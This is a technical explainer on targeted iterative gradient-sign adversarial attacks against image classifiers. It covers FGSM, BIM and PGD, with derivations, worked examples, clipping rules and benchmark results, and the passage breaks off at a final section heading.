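# Targeted iterative gradient-sign attacks on image classifiers: the method and the effect of the target class

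## Image classifiers and adversarial images

A targeted iterative gradient-sign attack alters a digital image so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories, gives it a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The attack takes many steps, each of which moves pixel values up or down by the same small amount. In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, Wang, Su and colleagues applied the method to a photograph of a tabby cat, with "car wheel" as the chosen label. "Tabby cat" is the source class, the class of the unmodified image, and "car wheel" is the target class. The altered photograph still looks like a cat to a person.

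Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered this weakness in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and obtained pictures of quite different things that one network labelled "ostrich". Many such pictures also misled networks that had other designs or were trained on other images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy recount this finding in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the much faster one-step sign method.

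Researchers now use these attacks largely for testing. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes attacks with full access to the network as the focus of rigorous robustness evaluation. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) uses iterative attacks to measure how steeply a classifier's error rises near an image. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) gives AI agents a security-audit task that includes the one-step version as the main gradient-based test.

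### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers, for red, green and blue. Each number lies between 0 and 255, or between 0 and 1 if the software divides by 255. Papers on attacks use both scales, so readers have to check which one applies before comparing the sizes of changes. A change of 1 on the first scale is a change of about 0.004 on the second. VGG-16, the network in the tabby-cat example, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each image is a list of 150,528 numbers.

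The network passes this list through a sequence of layers. *Smile detection in the wild based on transfer learning* (2018) describes the design as 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters, 3 by 3 in this network, across its input. Each filter has its own weights, which are numbers set during training, and its output is high wherever the local pattern matches them. The map of one filter's outputs over the whole picture is called a channel. *Learning in Wilson-Cowan model for metapopulation* (2024) lists 64 channels in VGG-16's first layer and 512 in each of its last six convolutional layers. Pooling steps between the layers keep only the largest value in each 2-by-2 window, which shrinks the maps from 224 values on a side to 7. The 13 convolutional layers have 4,224 channels in total.

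A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for an image, and its feature vector is the list of those numbers. The first fully connected layer of VGG-16, for instance, produces a feature vector with 4,096 entries. In the high layers, those nearest the output, photographs with very different pixels can have similar feature vectors. Images with almost the same pixels can also have very different feature vectors there, as an adversarial image and its original do.

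The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, so a network with 1,000 classes produces 1,000 logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all classes. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

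Training and attacking a network both require a single number that measures how far the output is from a desired label. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which for one image and one label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that label. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses this form. The table shows an example with an invented three-class classifier.

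| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Loss if this class is the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tabby cat | 5 | 148.4 | 0.727 | 0.32 |
| tiger cat | 4 | 54.6 | 0.268 | 1.32 |
| car wheel | 0 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 5.32 |

An attacker who wants the classifier to output "car wheel" starts from a loss of 5.32 and tries to reduce it. If the altered image has logits of 3, 2 and 6, the probability of "car wheel" is 0.936 and the loss is 0.07. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to all three changes none of them. The target class can therefore become the most probable because its own logit rises, because the others fall, or both.

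### The gradient with respect to the pixels

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. During training, the adjustable numbers are the weights, and the algorithm changes them slightly to lower the average loss over many fixed training images. An attack instead adjusts the pixel values of one image and keeps the weights fixed, which is why Kurakin and colleagues omit the weights from their notation.

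For VGG-16, this input gradient has 150,528 entries. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1 and the entry for one of them is −2, raising that value by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02. This estimate holds only for small changes, because the gradient changes with the image. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in a single backward pass.

Softmax and cross-entropy combine to give the first stage of that pass a simple form. The slope of the loss with respect to a logit is the probability of the class, minus 1 if the class is the desired label. With "car wheel" as the label, the slopes in the example are 0.727 for "tabby cat", 0.268 for "tiger cat" and −0.995 for "car wheel". Going downhill thus means raising the "car wheel" logit and lowering the other two, with more pressure on "tabby cat" because its probability is higher. The chain rule carries these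 slopes back to the image:

input gradient = 0.727 ∇z(tabby cat) + 0.268 ∇z(tiger cat) − 0.995 ∇z(car wheel),

where ∇z stands for the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels. Classes to which the network gives almost no probability hardly enter the sum, unless one of them is the target.

### Adversarial images, targets and access

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a wrong prediction while resembling a valid input to a human. The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the target class chosen by the attacker.

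An untargeted attack changes the image to increase the loss for the true class, which Wiyatno and colleagues liken to "undoing training". A targeted attack changes the image to decrease the loss for the target class. Training on a cat image mislabelled as the target class would also decrease that loss, but by changing the network instead of the image.

Researchers use the term "adversarial" differently. Kurakin and colleagues apply it to every image their procedures produce, whether or not the classifier gets it wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions of an error: the new label may differ from the classifier's earlier label, from the true label of the original image, or from the true label of the altered image. These definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is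 accurate and the perturbation is small. VGG-16 is only moderately accurate. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, its first choice matches the dataset's label for 70.79% of unmodified images. On the rest, its label differs from the dataset's before any attack begins, so an untargeted success rate that includes them is hard to interpret. A targeted success rate is easier to interpret, provided that the classifier did not already give the target label to the original image.

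Computing the input gradient requires knowledge of the network's structure and weights, which is called white-box access. With black-box access, an attacker works from the outputs alone or makes the image using another network and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the network under attack. Real intruders rarely have the weights of someone else's system, but Wiyatno and colleagues defend white-box access as a way to measure a model's worst-case performance. Researchers studying what happens inside their own network already have this access.

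### Two measures of a perturbation

Suppose an attack changes four pixel values by +3, −1, 0 and +2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The maximum-change measure, or L∞ norm, is the largest single change, ignoring sign, which is 3 in this example. The Euclidean measure, or L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is √(9 + 1 + 0 + 4) = √14, or about 3.7.

The two measures can rank perturbations differently. Changes of +2, −2, +2 and −2 have a lower maximum than before (2) but a higher Euclidean size (4). On a full-sized image, such as a VGG-16 input, changing all 150,528 values by 1 gives a maximum change of 1 and a Euclidean size of about 388, although few people would notice any difference. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives 255 on both measures. The faint change to every value is therefore larger by Euclidean size but far smaller by maximum change.

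The Euclidean size of a perturbation of n values lies between its maximum change and √n times that change. A sign attack tends towards the upper end of that range because it changes nearly all the values by equal amounts. Its natural limit is a cap on the maximum change, which the attacker can check one pixel value at a time. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that most studies measure perturbations by either Euclidean size or maximum change. Their own experiments use Euclidean size, so their results do not translate directly into limits on single pixel values.

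### ImageNet and its overlapping classes

The tabby cat comes from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs whose categories follow WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Most classifiers use a subset called ImageNet-1k, which comes from a yearly competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that it has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers chose the classes so that none is an ancestor of another in the ImageNet hierarchy. To test fine distinctions, they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds in 2012, bringing the number of breeds to 120.

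The rule about ancestors did not prevent classes from overlapping. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) lists pairs that are essentially duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook". In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues identified 151 problematic classes in 48 groups. Some groups contain near-synonyms, and others contain a part and its whole. They include "car wheel" because nearly every picture of a sports car or a minivan contains one.

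WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat and "tabby" as a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black, and most striped house cats fit both. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on ImageNet's training images. It assigned 57.2% of the pictures labelled "tiger cat" to "tabby cat", 23.8% to "tiger" and only 6.9% to "tiger cat". Some of that disagreement may be OpenCLIP's error, but Kisel and colleagues accept the share of tigers and conclude that they make up a good part of the class. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset by Model Consensus* (2021) proposes merging "tiger cat" into "tabby cat", along with 41 other mergers.

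Accuracy on ImageNet-1k is still the figure that vision papers report most often, despite problems with the dataset's labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and 33.3% of the images needed more than one label. They treat "laptop" and "notebook computer" as the same answer when they score models on the new labels, so an attack that changed a model's prediction from one to the other would succeed under the original labels but cause no error under theirs.

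Some wrong labels on ImageNet are much further from the correct one than others. Kurakin and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack is good enough on small datasets with a few distinct classes, but on ImageNet it may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore used targeted attacks aimed at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Wang and colleagues tried both extremes on the tabby cat, using the targets "car wheel", which has almost nothing in common with it, and "tiger cat", which many people would accept as a label for the unmodified photograph.

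## The gradient-sign step and its repetition

For any target class, the input gradient gives the slope of the loss for each pixel value, but the attacker must still choose how far to move each one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed a single step of equal size for every pixel value. The iterative attack repeats that step at a smaller size, recomputing the gradient each time.

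### The best step under a per-pixel limit

Let x be the image, written as a list of n pixel values, and J(x, y) the cross-entropy loss for label y. Let g be the gradient of J with respect to the pixels and η the perturbation. The budget ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel value. For small changes, the loss is close to a linear function of η:

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

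In an untargeted attack, y is the true class. The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible while every ηⱼ stays between −ε and ε. Each term involves only one pixel value, and changing one pixel value uses up none of the allowance of the others, so the attacker can choose every ηⱼ separately. If gⱼ is positive, the term gⱼηⱼ is largest at ηⱼ = ε. If gⱼ is negative, it is largest at ηⱼ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gⱼ|, and any smaller change would contribute less. The best perturbation is therefore

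η = ε sign(g),

where the sign function gives +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It raises the linear approximation of the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

A targeted attack lowers the loss for the target class t, so the step becomes η = −ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presents the one-step method in this form and stresses that it is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible perturbation. The step is optimal only for the linear approximation of the loss.

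Tiny changes to pixel values can have a large effect because their contributions add up across the whole image. Suppose the slopes for a VGG-16 input have an average size of 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Moving all 150,528 values by 1/255 in the right directions changes the linear approximation by about 5.9. If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only about 0.015 for slopes of equal size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy based their explanation of adversarial examples on how the total effect grows with the number of inputs.

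For a classifier with two classes and a linear score, the derivation is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. That ε is large, but the digits stay readable because they are almost pure black and white. With the same ε, a nonlinear network trained on all ten digits had an error rate of 89.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network reached 87.15% error with ε = 0.1.

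### What the sign discards

The sign step changes a pixel value by the same amount whether the slope of the loss with respect to it is 2 or 0.002. If the loss were linear, this would not hurt the attack, because changing the pixel value with the smaller slope would still help a little. On a curved loss, however, a full-sized change to a pixel value with a slope near zero brings almost no expected gain and may do harm that the linear approximation leaves out.

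Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, measure the lost information as the angle θ between the gradient and its sign vector. With two pixel values and a gradient of (0.5, 0.1), the sign vector is (1, 1) and the angle is 33.7 degrees. For a gradient without zero entries, the general formula is

cos θ = (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) / (√n ‖g‖₂),

where ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean size of the gradient. The cosine equals 1 only if all slopes have the same size, and it approaches 1/√n if a single slope dominates. For slopes that follow a bell curve around zero, it is about 0.80, which corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees.

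Cheng and colleagues therefore replace the sign vector with the gradient itself, scaled to the same Euclidean length. This improves the linearized loss more than a sign step does, but only because pixel values with large gradients can change by more than the step size α. If each pixel value can change by at most α per step, the sign vector is still the best choice for the linearized loss.

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the benefit of dropping the sign depended on which network classified the images. They attacked the Inception v3 classifier with 1,000 ImageNet pictures and ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Untargeted iterative attacks fooled Inception v3 on 100% of the images, with or without the sign. The images made with the sign fooled a different network, Inception v4, 29.4% of the time, and those made with the stretched gradient fooled it 41.9% of the time. A variant with an adjustable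 scale reached 48.7%, although Cheng and colleagues chose the scale using transfer results on the same networks. In targeted attacks on three networks at once, dropping the sign also helped somewhat on the attacked networks themselves. With an attack that randomly resizes the image, the average gains were 3.7% and 6.8% for the two variants.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the sign as an empirical choice that matters little when there are many dimensions. This view fits the untargeted results on the attacked network, but not the transfer results. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, collects several criticisms of the sign function and describes Raw Gradient Descent, a method that removes it.

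Discarding the gradient's size also keeps the step from shrinking when the network is confident. If a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9999, the slope of the true-class loss with respect to that class's logit is only −0.0001, and the input gradient is small as well. A step proportional to the gradient would hardly change the image, whereas a sign step keeps its full size. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks in *AttackBench* and found that nearly all the best ones separate the size of the step from the size of the gradient. An attack can do this by taking the gradient's sign or by dividing the gradient by its Euclidean norm.

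### The iterative update

Kurakin and colleagues turned the single step into a loop. With x₀ as the original image, the untargeted update adds the sign of the gradient of the true-class loss:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip{xₖ + α sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y_true))}.

The targeted update subtracts the sign of the gradient of the target-class loss:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip{xₖ − α sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, t))}.

Clip resets any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the valid range. Written out line by line, the targeted attack is:

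```
Input: original image X, target class t, step size α,
       budget ε, number of steps N

1  x ← X
2  repeat N times:
3      run the network on x and compute the loss J(x, t)
4      backpropagate to the pixels to obtain g = ∇ₓJ(x, t)
5      s ← sign(g)
6      x ← x − α s
7      clip x to the budget ε around X and to the valid range
8  return x
```

For the untargeted attack, the true class replaces t in lines 3 and 4, and line 6 adds α s instead of subtracting it. Each pass through the loop runs the network once forward and once backward, so ten steps take about ten times as much computation as FGSM. The loop does not guarantee success, and the attacker has to run the network once more on the final image to find out its label.

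Published formulas differ in ways that can mislead someone programming the attack. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, subtract the sign in an untargeted attack because they minimise the negative of the cross-entropy loss, so a minus sign does not always indicate a targeted attack. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the formula clips the step instead of the whole image, which, taken literally, would limit each step but not the total change. In *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the formula takes the gradient at the original image x, although the text correctly says that the attack adjusts its direction to the current gradient at every iteration.

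### Why the attack recomputes the gradient

The gradient at the original image describes the loss only near that image. A toy loss with two pixel values shows what goes wrong further away. Let u and v be the changes to the two values, and let the loss be

J = (u − 0.1)² + (v − 0.4)².

At the start, u = v = 0 and the loss J is 0.17. The gradient is (−0.2, −0.8), so raising either value lowers the loss. A single sign step with a budget of 0.4 raises both by 0.4. This brings v to its best value but takes u well past its own, and the loss falls to 0.09.

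Four steps of 0.1 do better. The first step brings u and v to 0.1 and lowers the loss to 0.09. The new gradient is (0, −0.6), so only v continues to rise, and the loss reaches 0 after the fourth step. If the best value of u were 0.15, u would alternate between 0.1 and 0.2, because steps of 0.1 cannot land between them.

Image classifiers have a different kind of curvature. Many of them, including VGG-16, use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. This divides the input space into regions where the logits are linear functions of the pixels, with slopes that change abruptly from one region to the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight line from an original image to its FGSM image crosses many such regions, more than lines in random directions do. The paper treats this as evidence against the linear explanation of adversarial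 examples. The number of crossings does not show how much the slopes change, since neighboring regions can have similar slopes. But the crossings do mean that the starting gradient is no longer exact along most of the path, and an iterative attack can respond to the changes.

The softmax function adds curvature even if the logits are linear, because each class's weight in the input gradient changes with its probability. If a class other than the target overtakes the source class during a targeted attack, the gradient at the next step puts more weight on lowering its score.

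Recomputing the gradient does not guarantee the best image within the budget. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that the loss can have many local minima, so even a good iterative attack may end at one that is not the lowest.

### A four-pixel example

A linear classifier with four pixel values is small enough to follow by hand. The original image is (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1), the target is "car wheel", and the step size is 0.12. The logits are weighted sums of the pixel values, with these weights:

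| Class | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tabby cat | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tiger cat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| car wheel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At the start, the tabby cat logit is 3 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 3.0. The tiger cat logit is 2 × 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.4, and the car wheel logit is 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.616, 0.338 and 0.046.

The rows of weights are the gradients of the logits, so the formula for the input gradient gives 2.52, 0.95, −0.62 and −1.91 for the four pixels. The attack moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first two pixel values and raises the last two. These directions stay the same at every step because the entries for pixels 1 and 2 are always sums of positive terms, the entry for pixel 3 is always minus the tabby cat probability, and the entry for pixel 4 is always −2 times the combined probability of the two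 cat classes.

| Step | Pixel values | Tabby cat logit | Tiger cat logit | Car wheel logit | Label | Target-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10) | 3.00 | 2.40 | 0.40 | tabby cat | 3.08 |
| 1 | (0.68, 0.48, 0.32, 0.22) | 2.52 | 2.16 | 0.76 | tabby cat | 2.39 |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.36, 0.44, 0.34) | 2.04 | 1.92 | 1.12 | tabby cat | 1.75 |
| 3 | (0.44, 0.24, 0.56, 0.46) | 1.56 | 1.68 | 1.48 | tiger cat | 1.20 |
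| 4 | (0.32, 0.12, 0.68, 0.58) | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.84 | car wheel | 0.76 |

The budget has to be at least 0.48 for all four steps to take full effect. Each step lowers the "tabby cat" logit by 0.48 and the "tiger cat" logit by 0.24, and raises the "car wheel" logit by 0.36. The "tiger cat" logit falls more slowly than the "tabby cat" logit because it has a positive weight on pixel 3, which the attack brightens to raise the "car wheel" logit. As a result, the classifier labels the image "tiger cat" on the way to the target label, "car wheel".

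An untargeted attack would produce the same images here, because the gradient of the true-class loss gives the same four directions. It would succeed after the third step, when the label changes to "tiger cat", while the targeted attack needs a fourth step.

In the example, the linear approximation overestimates how far the loss falls. The sizes of the four starting slopes add up to 6.00, so the approximation predicts that the first step will lower the loss by 0.12 × 6.00 = 0.72, but the actual drop is 0.70. Over all four steps, the starting gradient predicts a drop of 2.88, but the loss falls by only 2.32. For a first step proportional to the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest change is 0.12, the predicted drop is 0.54, less than the sign step's 0.72.

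Since the signs never change, a single step of 0.48 would produce the same final image. With linear logits and constant signs, repeating the step only reveals how the intermediate images are labeled. Repetition helps on deep networks, where the signs change.

### One step against many on ImageNet

Using Inception v3 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM, the untargeted iterative attack and an iterative attack targeting the least likely class. The budget ranged from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the iterative attacks changed each pixel value by 1 per step.

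FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy changed little as the budget rose to 32, then fell slowly to almost zero at 128. By then the noise had made the images unrecognisable to people too, so those errors are weak evidence about the network. The untargeted iterative attack reduced accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48 but did not improve at larger ones. The targeted iterative attack made the network misclassify most images even with a fairly small budget. Kurakin and colleagues kept to budgets of 16 or less in their later experiments because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

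*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports exact figures for Inception v3. The table gives the share of validation images that the network still classified correctly after each attack. Accuracy on unmodified images varies between rows because the networks were at slightly different stages of training.

| Attack | Unmodified | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
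|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, away from the true class (FGSM) | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step, towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterative, away from the true class | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Repeating the step strengthened the attack with both kinds of loss, but far more when the attack had a target. At ε = 16, repetition reduced accuracy from 36.7% to 25.9% without a target and from 29.5% to 0.7% with one. Accuracy measures only how often the network gives the true label, so these figures are not targeted success rates. A misclassified image may have received a label other than the target.

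The attack's failure on 26% of images in the third row probably does not reflect a limit of the method. Cheng and colleagues' untargeted iterative attack succeeded on every image against Inception v3 at the same budget, although they used different images and a step size of 1.6. Neither of the 2016 papers explains why the attack failed on so many images. The choice of software library may partly explain such failures. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which summarises the AttackBench results, warns that the same attack can perform very differently from one library to another.

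The stronger attacks also produced images that were less likely to fool a different network. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* took images that had fooled one Inception v3 network and tested them on a second, trained from different starting weights. With ε = 16, 56% of the FGSM images fooled the second network, compared with 46% of the untargeted iterative images and 13% of those aimed at the least likely class. The paper suggests that iterative attacks fit one network's weights too closely.

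In Kurakin and colleagues' test on randomly chosen images with ε = 16, printing the images and photographing them with a phone undid 12.5% of the errors caused by FGSM, 40.4% of those caused by the untargeted iterative attack and 72.2% of those caused by the targeted one. The order of the three attacks matches the transfer results, though each group contained only about a hundred images.

### How researchers use the method in 2025 and 2026

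The 2016 comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, but the attack is still regularly used as a standard test and as a component of newer attacks. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses it as one of seven attacks to test a detector of adversarial images, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. The attack's code comes from torchattacks, a public library.

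The iterative sign attack also remains competitive when the attacker has the network's weights. Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest successful perturbations found by any of the tested attacks, with 100% as a perfect match. Under a maximum-change limit, the iterative sign attack scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on ImageNet, which placed it among the top five on both. The best attacks scored 97.6% and 99.2%. FGSM scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10 and was among the five worst. Cinà and colleagues counted any misclassification as a success, so their ranking may not hold for attacks that must produce a particular label.

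The plain iterative attack now serves mostly as a baseline in work on transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made untargeted adversarial images on the network ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images, and the iterative attack fooled it on 99.6%. When the images were transferred to VGG-16, FGSM succeeded on 54.6% and the iterative attack on 36.5%. The plain iterative attack transferred worst of all the gradient-based attacks they compared.

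Newer attacks keep the loop and change the gradient that enters the sign function. The most common addition is momentum, which combines the current gradient with those of earlier steps so that the direction changes less abruptly. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, momentum raised success on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%. Another version restores some of the discarded information by giving larger steps to pixel values with steeper slopes, and reached 45.6%. Liang and colleagues compute the gradient on copies of the image distorted as if the camera had moved. With ResNet-50 as the attacked network, this raised success on a different type of network, ConViT, from 13.7% with momentum alone to 49.3%.

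### The names of the attack

The iterative sign attack has several names, some of which refer to more than one version. Kurakin and colleagues called the untargeted form the "basic iterative method", which others shorten to BIM. They called the targeted form the "iterative least-likely class method" because the least-likely class was the only target they used with it. Papers on transfer usually call the attack I-FGSM or iterative FGSM.

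| Name | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Basic iterative method, BIM, "iter. basic" | Untargeted: add the sign of the gradient of the true-class loss |
| I-FGSM, iterative FGSM | The same untargeted update, though some papers also use the name for targeted attacks |
| Iterative least-likely class method, "iter. l.l." | Targeted: subtract the sign of the gradient of the loss for the least likely class |
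| Iterative gradient sign | Targeted at any chosen class in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* |

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper on a widely used software library, states that the original BIM aimed at the least likely class, but Kurakin and colleagues defined BIM and the least-likely-class attack as separate methods. The library lets the user choose the target. It implements BIM as a special case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a closely related attack. PGD often starts from a random point within the budget, whereas BIM starts from the original image.

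The name BIM does not always mean a sign step under a per-pixel limit, since Cinà and colleagues also list versions for Euclidean budgets. So to identify the attack in a given paper, a reader needs to check which class the loss refers to, whether the update raises or lowers that loss, and how the budget is measured.

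## Step size, number of steps and clipping

An iterative sign attack has three settings: the step size α, the number of steps N and the budget ε. Together with the clipping rule, they determine which images the attack can reach.

### Two kinds of clipping

"Clipping" can mean two operations. One keeps each pixel value between 0 and 255, the range an ordinary image file can store. The other keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value, where the attacker chooses ε.

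Kurakin and colleagues combine both operations in one formula. If X is the original value and X′ the value after a step, the clipped value is

min(255, X + ε, max(0, X − ε, X′)).

The inner part raises values that are too low, and the outer part lowers values that are too high. The table follows three pixel values through the third step of an attack with ε = 8 and α = 3.

| Original | Before the step | After the step | Allowed interval | After clipping |
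|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 106 | 109 | 92 to 108 | 108 |
| 250 | 255 | 258 | 242 to 255 | 255 |
| 60 | 60 | 63 | 52 to 68 | 63 |

For the value that began at 100, the inner part gives max(0, 92, 109) = 109 and the outer part gives min(255, 108, 109) = 108, so the budget sets the limit. The value that began at 250 can fall by 8 but rise by only 5, because the valid range ends at 255. The last value went up and then down in the first two steps and needs no clipping.

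Not every published formula clips to both the perturbation budget and the valid pixel range. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin et al.) defines clipping by the budget alone, so anyone implementing its formula has to add the clip to the valid range. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng et al.) uses one clipping function for both.

Some papers also distinguish clipping from projection, which means moving an image to the nearest allowed one. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as projecting "instead of clipping". Under a per-pixel limit ε, the two are the same operation. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) writes the projection as max(min(δ, ε), −ε), where δ is the change to a pixel value. They differ only under other limits, such as a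 Euclidean one, where projection shrinks the whole perturbation.

### How far a pixel value can move

Each step changes a pixel value by at most α, and clipping limits the total change to ε. After N steps from the original image, the total change is therefore at most the smaller of Nα and ε. Without clipping to ε, the limit is Nα, so ten steps of size 2 can change a pixel value by 20, regardless of the stated ε.

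An attacker can also choose α so that clipping to the budget is unnecessary. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) sets α = ε/N, although pixel values must still be kept within the valid range. With this step size, a pixel value uses its whole budget only if it moves in the same direction at every step. With ε = 16 and ten steps of 1.6, a value that moves in one direction for eight steps and the opposite direction for two ends up only 9.6 from its original value.

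The meaning of ε can also differ between papers. In the one-step attack, ε is both the step size and the budget, but a paper on the iterative attack may use ε for the step size. For example, a paper might give "ε = 0.01" and ten steps on the 0-to-1 scale. If ε is the budget, no pixel value changes by more than 0.01, or about 2.6 on the 0-to-255 scale. If ε is the step size and there is no separate budget, the change can reach 0.1, or about 26. The software library CleverHans avoids this confusion by using separate parameters for the step size and the budget, as described in its *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

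### Rules for the number of steps

Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. This gives 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8, and 20 for ε = 16, where the two expressions are equal. They chose the rule heuristically to allow enough steps to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

Under this rule, a pixel value can reach its limit only if it rarely changes direction. With 20 steps and a budget of 16, it can step backwards twice and still end at its limit. With 5 steps and a budget of 4, a single backward step prevents it from reaching the limit. With α = 1, pixel values remain whole numbers, so saving the image does not round them.

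Later work often allows more total movement relative to ε. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used PGD on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The table compares several settings by the ratio of Nα to ε. At a ratio of 1, a pixel value starting from the original image can just reach its limit. The MNIST row uses the 0-to-1 scale, and the others use the 0-to-255 scale.

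| Setting | ε | α | N | Nα/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, ImageNet | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, during training | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Torchattacks, defaults for the momentum attack | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2.50 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, hardest test | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5.00 |

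Targeted attacks may need more steps than untargeted ones. When Dong and colleagues won both attack contests at a 2017 competition, they used 10 steps for the untargeted entry and 20 or 40 for the targeted one, depending on the budget. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found in *On Success and Simplicity* that the usual maximum of 20 steps is too low for targeted images meant to transfer. Transfer success levelled off quickly for untargeted attacks but took many more steps for targeted ones. Comparing the two after ten steps may therefore measure how fast they converge instead of how strong they are.

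### Steps that are too large or too small

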